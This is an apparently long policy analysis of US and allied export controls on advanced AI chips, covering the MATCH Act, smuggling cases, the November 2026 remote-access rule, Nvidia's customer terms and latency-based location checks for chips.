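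A separate part of entry 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory that transfers more than two gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, sell more than 80% of this memory, so the control depends mainly on what they do. They need an American licence to ship the memory to China, but the customs records and the factories are under South Korean jurisdiction.

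Foundries cannot accept every customer's word about a chip's performance. In 2024, it emerged that TSMC had made chips for a Chinese designer that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. BIS responded in January 2025 with a presumption that any processor made with 16-nanometre or more advanced technology is a controlled data centre chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption with a statement of the chip's performance, but only from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Alternatively, it can show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion), provided that either an approved company packages the chip or the foundry does so itself outside China.

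Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025. A Taiwanese company that supplies them without a permit now breaks Taiwanese as well as American law, so Taiwanese prosecutors can act without waiting for an American request.

### What the MATCH Act would demand of allies

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close the gaps between American and allied controls. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If negotiations failed, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign-made machines (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

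The Senate version also covered repairs, software updates and other services for machines at designated Chinese factories. ASML's customers need this support to keep production running, so withdrawing it would affect machines already in China. Critics argue that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and learn to maintain and copy them, according to IO+.

The Dutch foreign minister said on a visit to Beijing in November that his government was trying to stop the bill. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who told Politico that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". Germany also objects. European politicians complain of a double standard, since Washington would block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips to China, and the January rule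 supports their complaint.

The bill could also leave companies unable to comply with both American and Chinese law. According to IO+, under decrees that China issued in 2026, a foreign company risks heavy penalties if it breaks a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML, for example, could violate Chinese rules if it stopped servicing a machine in Shanghai and American rules if it continued. Allied governments can shield their companies from some of this pressure by making the decision themselves, but that requires them to share Washington's view of the threat from China, and many European governments are currently more worried about Russia.

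Governments already have a voluntary alternative in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate their export control lists. Members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block changes.

### Why a private body cannot replace export law

Chip designers and server makers could agree among themselves not to supply Chinese military researchers, and they would probably write the rule well. It would bind the companies that signed it and, through sales contracts, their direct customers. But a trader who bought servers from a distributor's customer in a third country would have no agreement with any of those companies, and so would not be bound.

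Finding out what happened would be even harder. A manufacturer can ask a customer where its servers are and stop supplying it if the answer is unsatisfactory, but it lacks the powers of customs officers and investigators, who can open a container at a port, demand a freight company's records or get a warrant for a suspect's phone. They can also share intelligence that they could not give to a trade association.

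An industry association could hold a hearing, but non-members could refuse to attend. Its harshest penalty would be cutting off supplies, which would not recover chips that had already left and could breach antitrust law if competitors did it together. The government can seize the chips, freeze the proceeds and imprison the people responsible. It can also put a foreign buyer on the Entity List, which requires every American supplier, including non-members, to stop supplying that buyer at once.

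Such an association would also have to act against its members' commercial interests. China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia seems unlikely to vote for a stricter private rule, especially if a rival could take the lost sales.

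Companies sometimes do more than the law requires. Nvidia stopped licensed H200 shipments, and on 30 November 2026 it said it would require specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use software that can track its processors. But Nvidia took these steps under heavy political pressure and can reverse them.

### What the law borrows from industry

BIS relies on industry for much of the technical content of its rules. The factor of 2 in the TPP formula follows the convention in chipmakers' datasheets, and the formula uses the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises. A company that exaggerates its chip's speed may therefore bring the chip under export control. The entry on memory refers to the memory standards set by JEDEC, an industry association, but applies whether or not a product conforms to them. Otherwise, a manufacturer could escape control by departing slightly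 from the standard.

Committees of industry experts advise BIS on such definitions. After the first rule, BIS worked with them extensively to revise the limits in 3A090, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS also answered 43 public comments on 78 topics. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the entry. Some companies wanted more consultation and more time before rules took effect, but BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

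Much of the daily checking also falls to companies. Their compliance departments screen customers against the Entity List and look for the "red flags" that BIS publishes. Suppliers can use a model certificate to tell the next company in the chain whether a product falls under the foreign direct product rule. Some chip designers must give foundries information about their orders, which the foundries must report to BIS. Because a foundry sees every design it manufactures, it can notice a suspicious order before a customs officer could.

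Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of chips before each shipment to China and confirm that they perform as the licence application claims. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale, but it can take a fee for the test. This creates the same conflict of interest as with private auditors of AI developers, though it should matter less here because a second laboratory can measure a chip's speed again, and BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Testing can establish that a shipment contains H200s, but it cannot establish whether the buyer will keep them.

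### Prosecutions, smuggling and staff

In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In a much larger case in March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert servers to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China, and that the defendants had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Smuggling generally relies on intermediaries in third countries and false statements about the goods or their final user.

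BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction without a criminal trial. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of equipment to SMIC through South Korea.

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little the authorities can see once chips leave the first buyer. The central estimate is less than a sixth of the number that the Commerce Department had approved for legal sale by May 2026. A change in licensing policy can therefore matter more than a large improvement in enforcement.

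In 2025, BIS had fewer than 600 employees for all its export controls, and a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer cannot regularly visit even the region's largest data centres, let alone count their chips.

The Megaspeed case raised doubts about enforcement that went beyond staffing. The company, a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times account cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Megaspeed went onto the Entity List only about a year later, after the allegations had become a political scandal.

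Employees of distributors and freight companies may see export violations that officials miss. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report them between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. A fine as large as Applied Materials' would bring a reward of $25 million to $76 million. The rewards could attract information from insiders at little cost to taxpayers, but BIS would still need investigators to follow up the reports. Neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues mention the Act among the chip measures that Congress was considering for the annual defence bill.

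### Lost sales, substitution and changing policy

Companies object that the controls cost them sales without stopping China. According to IO+, the MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales at risk for ASML, though estimates usually count only the $1 billion to $1.5 billion it earns from servicing machines in China. Lost revenue can also mean less money for research. ASML's long queue of other customers softens the loss for now, but demand for chipmaking equipment has often fallen sharply.

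ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that cutting off sales would make Chinese companies develop competing machines faster. The Trump administration made a related argument for selling Nvidia's H200 chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The reasoning is that Chinese developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips will have less reason to buy Huawei's.

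John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use the machines it buys to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out anyway. China's response to the H200 gives his argument some support. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If Beijing favours domestic chips even when American ones are available, lifting the controls would not end substitution, and the controls are not responsible for all of Nvidia's lost sales.

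Defenders of the controls add that substitution takes time, and that even a temporary lead may justify the controls. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips there and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the advantage would shrink to less than four times. Given the smuggling estimates, no government could achieve the conditions behind the first figure, but the gap between the two figures is large enough that it would remain even if they were considerably wrong.

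The objection about political instability is harder to answer. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed its sale again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. It issued a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, abandoned it in May, and allowed sales of the H200 to China less than a year later. Companies that need years to build a foundry or data centre cannot plan around rules that change every few months, and allies have less reason to give up sales that Washington may soon allow American companies to make.

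Private standards can change just as suddenly, as when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The main limits would last longer if Congress put them into a statute, which a president cannot revise alone.

### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress was close to doing this in early December. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland. House and Senate leaders had already approved their inclusion. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a useful way to pass measures that might fail alone. But the final text was not yet public, and both houses still had to vote on it.

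The AI OVERWATCH Act is the most important of the three for chip sales. Its original version would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports to China, and would have let Congress block them by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 2 in January. Because a president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would often have needed a two-thirds majority to stop a sale the president wanted.

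The revised bill would instead ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, while Eastland, writing a few days later, says it would last at least 18 months. The bill also covers remote access to such chips. The Chip Security Act, the second of the three, would require a way to track exported chips.

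In the third, the MATCH Act, the sponsors kept the period for negotiating with allies and the duty to impose American controls if the talks fail, but they softened the servicing provision. ASML and other equipment makers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so.

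## Controls on renting computing power

For years, a company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could rent one abroad, because a cloud provider does not send its customer any goods, software or technology. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was therefore outside its rules, and cloud companies came to rely on that advice.

The gap mattered more once the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined the ten largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of these chips to China, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent legally.

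A rule that took effect in November 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that the rule still covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But the rule did not expressly mention renting. In May 2025, BIS told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider trained AI models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Suppliers therefore had to be careful, but the guidance did not prohibit the rental itself.

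### The AI Diffusion Rule

*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (Mondaq, 2025) describes the exceptions to the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licence requirement of January 2025. Exporters could have supplied 18 allies, including Japan and the Netherlands, without a licence. BIS would have presumed approval for exports to many other countries, up to a national cap. Most buyers could also have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips by the White House's estimate.

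Large cloud companies could have obtained a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

Companies and allied governments protested against the rule. The Trump administration never enforced it but left it on the books for nearly two years. Some of its provisions repeated older BIS guidance, and suppliers could not be sure whether that guidance still applied, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. In November 2026, BIS formally removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country tiers and the control on model weights. The replacement regulates fewer destinations but focuses much more on who uses the chips after delivery.

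### The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP

BIS released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies before BIS has considered public comments. It took effect on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS said in a press release (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets this unusual statement as a sign that government agencies disagreed about the rule.

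The main addition, section 744.24 of the export regulations, now requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Under export law, an exporter also "knows" this if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the processing performance of all the chips involved. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case.

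National Law Review takes the TPP of an H100 as 15,832, which gives the following number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold. If the provider spreads the chips over several sites, BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single unit. A digital connection is enough to link them.

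| H100s rented to one Chinese company | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 at one site | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 at one site | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| 400 at each of two unlinked sites | 6,332,800 per site | No |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 together | Yes |

The total size of the data centre does not matter for this test. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold. The permitted number is smaller for newer chips. 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips exceed the threshold, as do four of the racks in which Nvidia sells them.

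WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much. It is also low compared with what frontier training requires. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years for 10<sup>26</sup>. But the rule is also meant to limit running models, which can take far fewer chips than training.

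A low threshold also compensates for a weakness in how BIS counts. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, it has 7,000 chips and no provider exceeds the limit. Each provider sees only its own share, and none has to report rentals below the threshold. Splitting the chips across providers makes it harder to train one large model, but it matters less for answering millions of separate chatbot questions.

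### Owners, middlemen and changes of use

A customer counts towards the threshold if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. For example, a cloud customer registered in Singapore counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing. Companies could try to avoid this test by moving a headquarters or spinning off a subsidiary, so BIS also expects data centres to check whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, goes further and treats such ownership or control as enough to require a licence. The difference could matter to a start-up headquartered in Singapore with a controlling investor in Shanghai.

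The controls also cover indirect access, as when a permitted customer rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company that never appears in the data centre's accounts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and data centres may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

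BIS also regulates chips that have already left the United States, by treating a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law covers. If a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s to serve Thai banks, then loses a contract and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence from BIS even though the chips have not moved. This applies even if the data centre bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export.

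A data centre that serves only a "commercial recommender system" does not need the licence, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. A Chinese online retailer can therefore rent chips without the licence to choose which shoes to show a shopper, but not to write their descriptions. Because the same chips can do both, applying the rule requires someone to check what the customer is running.

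Data centres that already exceeded the threshold before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

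BIS's reading of the 2023 rule caused more surprise. It now says that chips were "for" a Chinese company whenever that company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning that it had more than half of the computing power. This test can catch sites too small for the new threshold. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company, the rented chips have an aggregate TPP of only about 9.5 million, but the customer has 60% of the capacity. BIS wants companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

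### Five countries with a licence requirement of their own

Exporters now also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how the chips will be used. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

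Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries, but their suppliers have to report every month. The reports list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to a summary in National Law Review (2026). BIS will therefore have an ongoing record of how many chips each American company installs in Malaysia. The exemption helps Amazon or Microsoft get chips into the country, but they still can't rent them out freely, because section 744.24 also applies to American operators abroad.

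BIS thinks other governments should help prevent evasion. It will watch for countries that tolerate it, and has threatened them with import restrictions, wider licence requirements and a lower status under export law.

### How suppliers and the state share the work

BIS cannot question every customer of every foreign data centre, so the rule requires companies in the supply chain to collect the information. The government still makes the decisions that need legal authority.

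| Task | Chip suppliers and data centres | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom the rule binds | No formal role | Sets the threshold and lists the countries |
| Writing the rule | Can comment until 19 January 2027 | Issues and revises it |
| Finding out what happened | Question customers, trace owners, keep records | Receives reports and can demand records |
| Judging the case | Try to resolve warning signs before a sale | Grants or refuses licences and brings charges |
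| Imposing a sanction | Stop supplying | Fines, prison, the Entity List |

Before shipping servers to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, a server maker must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including what they revealed about ownership, and be able to give that information to BIS. If the maker concludes that it does not need a licence under section 744.24, it must still warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one.

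In practice, a data centre that wants more chips has to answer the seller's questions, because BIS treats a refusal, or an inability to provide enough information, as a red flag. Unless the seller resolves the doubt, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use, and shipping without a licence then exposes the seller to penalties under export law.

This partly makes up for BIS's lack of power to compel disclosure abroad. Unlike a member of a private association, a seller that ignores a buyer's suspicious silence risks prosecution, as does any competitor that does the same. The pressure on a data centre to answer is strongest when it is buying chips. An operator that already has all the chips it needs can refuse more easily, although it would still risk being put on the Entity List and having trouble with its next order.

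Companies can also give false answers. A shell company may have genuine papers and a director who knows nothing about its real owner, and a server maker in Texas has few ways to find out who that owner is. Private checks can produce leads and a written record that can later prove a company lied, but investigators still have to compare different suppliers' records and visit the sites.

### Older plans for customer checks

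Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed customer checks for a broader purpose in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government to make cloud providers identify customers that use enough computing power to develop frontier models, keep records on them and report high-risk ones. They modeled the scheme on banking, where such checks are routine. Government and industry would design it together and update the computing threshold as technology changed, so that the scheme would not cover ordinary customers.

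Egan and Heim argued that controls on renting chips can be more precise than a ban on selling them, because a provider can limit each customer's computing power or cut it off. Their scheme would also give the government early notice of unexpected advances in AI.

The November rule follows their method but has a narrower aim. It covers a Chinese company training a harmless translation model but not an American or French company training a dangerous one. For a regulator concerned with the safety of all frontier models, the nationality test leaves out most of the relevant companies.

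The Commerce Department proposed another version in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners, and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The identity checks would have applied no matter how little computing power a customer rented, so a designer in Portugal renting one small server would have had to go through them.

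The comment period ended in April 2024, and the department appears never to have issued a final version. President Trump later revoked the executive order of October 2023, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The department could still revive the identity checks, because they were based on an order from January 2021 that the revocation did not affect.

Without such a rule, the controls leave a gap inside the United States. Section 744.24 covers chips exported or transferred abroad. As National Law Review points out, chips in an American data centre have never left the country, so a Chinese company can rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without triggering the new licence requirement, while renting them in Johor would trigger it. American investigators can search a building in Virginia much more easily, but nobody has to tell them that the company is renting chips there.

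### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered closing both gaps by statute. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to this list. BIS could then require a licence for remote access, including access to chips inside the United States, without having to argue that a chip has been "transferred" when it has not moved.

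The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. It is not one of the three chip bills planned for the annual defence bill, although the revised AI OVERWATCH Act overlaps with it. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The delay also matters for the November rule. BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power, and WilmerHale therefore doubts that existing law authorises every part of the rule. The doubt is greatest where a foreign operator provides a service with chips it already owns. BIS has a stronger legal basis for attaching conditions to a new shipment, since Congress clearly gave it power over exports and their end uses.

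A company could struggle to get a court to settle the question, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. The company might have to wait until BIS tried to penalise it. Many operators will probably comply rather than risk losing their supply of chips by relying on a legal argument, but a statute would give cautious providers more certainty and make the rule harder for a later administration to drop.

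### Rules in the host countries

A data centre also has to follow the law of the country it is in. Malaysia, which has attracted many new data centres, has required a permit since July 2025 to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies have to notify the government at least 30 days ahead. The permit helps officials stop chips from leaving for China, but it doesn't cover renting out their computing power, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

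In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could check one figure against the other. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site that imported 8,000 of the chips should be able to draw about 10 megawatts, plus cooling. If it never uses more than two megawatts, the chips may be idle, still in their boxes or elsewhere, and an inspector would have good reason to visit.

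These figures would show how many chips are running but not who is using them. To satisfy the American rule, a data centre must also disclose who owns its customers, which Malaysia's announcement, as reported, does not cover. Malaysia also has no obvious reason to stop Chinese companies from renting, because they bring in business and Malaysia does not share the arms embargo on which the American list is based.

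Host governments can inspect a building, require local records and revoke an operating permit, which BIS cannot do. When BIS decides whether to license shipments to the five countries, it considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, so a government that counts chips reliably may get more of them. If a government prohibited its data centres from passing customer data abroad, they would have to choose between breaking local law and facing the American presumption, which applies even if the operator is unable to answer.

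### Privacy, cost and lost customers

Customers may not want a cloud provider to pass information about them to a foreign chip seller, which may have to hand it to the US government. The names of a company's owners can be personal data, and the amount of computing power it rents can reveal to a competitor how large a model it is preparing. A data centre could be just as reluctant to show its customer list to a supplier that also sells to its rivals.

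Defenders of customer checks can reply that most checks need only identity, ownership and chip-hours, that providers already record much of this for billing, and that nobody has to read the customer's data. This is a good reply for a simple threshold, but a weaker one for the November rule, which also requires companies to know whether a system only recommends products and whether a customer is training a model for someone else. BIS could reduce the risk to trade secrets by letting data centres send sensitive details directly to the government, but such disclosure could still be hard to reconcile with privacy laws in some host countries.

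Compliance will cost small providers more per customer than large ones. Amazon can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers, while a new company with one data centre has to read the same 132 pages of rules. Providers that rent only a few chips to Chinese customers fall below the threshold for needing a licence, but their suppliers still have to ask the questions. A shared industry questionnaire would make the answers cheaper to collect and easier to compare, though BIS would still have to decide whether they were good enough.

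Operators with several sites can also reduce their legal risk by separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, an option Morrison Foerster raises. They would lose some of the efficiency of a shared network. The separation could still serve the rule's purpose, since chips that cannot work together are less useful for training a large model.

Lost business could be the largest cost. Data centres in Southeast Asia that were built for Chinese customers may have to interrupt their services, and some borrowed money in the expectation of that income. Customers cannot avoid the rule by moving to another host country, because it covers controlled chips anywhere outside the United States. They could switch to Chinese chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export law, but it has little influence over a Chinese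 company that uses them at home.

Licences could reduce the loss if BIS granted them for customers that posed little risk, but its wider policy makes it hard to predict whether it will. The Commerce Department has approved large sales of chips to Alibaba, yet a foreign data centre now needs permission to rent 758 H100s to the same company.

The complaint about fairness is harder to answer because operators that relied on the 2009 advice built data centres for a business that BIS now considers to have been partly illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. A company that reports itself may admit to a violation that a court would not have found, but staying silent may look evasive if BIS later investigates. BIS could resolve much of this by promising not to penalise rentals that ended or received a licence within the 90 days.

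## Supplier contracts and chip location checks

A company that dominates its market can enforce rules through its sales contracts, without a standards body or a government licence. Nvidia has about 70% of the AI chip market, so it can set conditions for its customers and stop supplying any that break them. Because it decides alone, it faces much less antitrust risk than a group of suppliers that agreed to a boycott.

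### The terms Nvidia has set

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of its chips. The requirement covers "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, and is meant to support audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

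Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that do not comply. It also has not given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify locations during an audit, TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports.

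Nvidia announced these measures itself, but another reported condition comes from unnamed sources. According to Mint, CNBC reported on 17 November that Nvidia had indicated it would not sell chips to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026).

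If the report is accurate, Nvidia's condition is looser than American law in some cases and stricter in others. A foreign provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and still buy from Nvidia, although the November rule on remote access requires a licence for more than 757. A provider with 1,000 H100s that rented 300 to each of two Chinese companies would be below that threshold, and neither customer would have more than half of the computing power. But Nvidia would refuse to sell to that provider, because the two customers together would rent 60% of its chips.

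### What a refusal to sell can achieve

Nvidia has already stopped selling to at least one customer, the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that its general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but is still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

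Nvidia stopped the sales in summer 2025, more than a year before the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List. But it was not especially quick to act. Huang had known of a federal investigation into Megaspeed since "sometime in 2024", according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026).

A supplier can also do little when a customer refuses an inspection. Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed, but it could not get a search warrant or seize chips it had already delivered. Its contracts are even less useful against later buyers. Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia can require its customers to impose the same terms on their own buyers, but it has to rely on each reseller to do so.

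A supplier also has a commercial reason not to screen its customers too closely. After Nvidia's general counsel testified to two House committees, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that the company probably had controls "like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast is a critic of Nvidia, but outsiders cannot easily check his claim because the company does not have to publish how it screens customers.

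Refusing to sell works only while customers have no good alternative. Leading AI developers are turning to their own chips and to other suppliers. JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia now has 39% of the deals these developers have signed for future computing power, down from over 80% between 2023 and 2025, NDTV Profit reports. A small neocloud has fewer options than OpenAI, so Nvidia's terms will probably remain effective against neoclouds for longer.

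### How signal delay limits distance

Location checks could help a supplier notice when chips have moved. Satellite positioning works poorly for chips inside a data centre, so most proposals rely on measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a message. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the method. GeoComply sells location checks, so it would benefit from a mandate.

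A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result. The signature shows that the answer came from that particular chip, and the server records how long the exchange took. Because the number is different each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the chip can be no further away than light could travel in half the total time:

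maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives 5 × 200 = 1,000 km.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fibre |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km |
| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km |

Suppose a server in Singapore checks the location of a chip that is supposed to be in the same city. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the response arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen. A smuggler could delay the response but could not speed it up past this limit, because no signal travels faster than light.

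The limit is less strict if someone replaces the fibre with a radio link, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious inspector would therefore take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, because cables rarely run in a straight line, and network equipment and the chip itself take time to process the message. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to this limit, so a slow answer may come from a nearby chip. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. But the method is much better at distinguishing Singapore from Shenzhen than one building from another. It is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a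 server there would need an answer within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Vietnam.

The main practical problem is a chip that does not respond. It could be in China, but it could also be broken, in storage or on a network that blocks outside connections. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to respond, someone would have to find out what had happened to 1,000 chips, which would be difficult for BIS because it has so few officers abroad.

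An attacker could also defeat the check by extracting a chip's secret key and using it on a computer near the server to answer in the chip's place. Even an accurate location does not reveal who is renting the chip.

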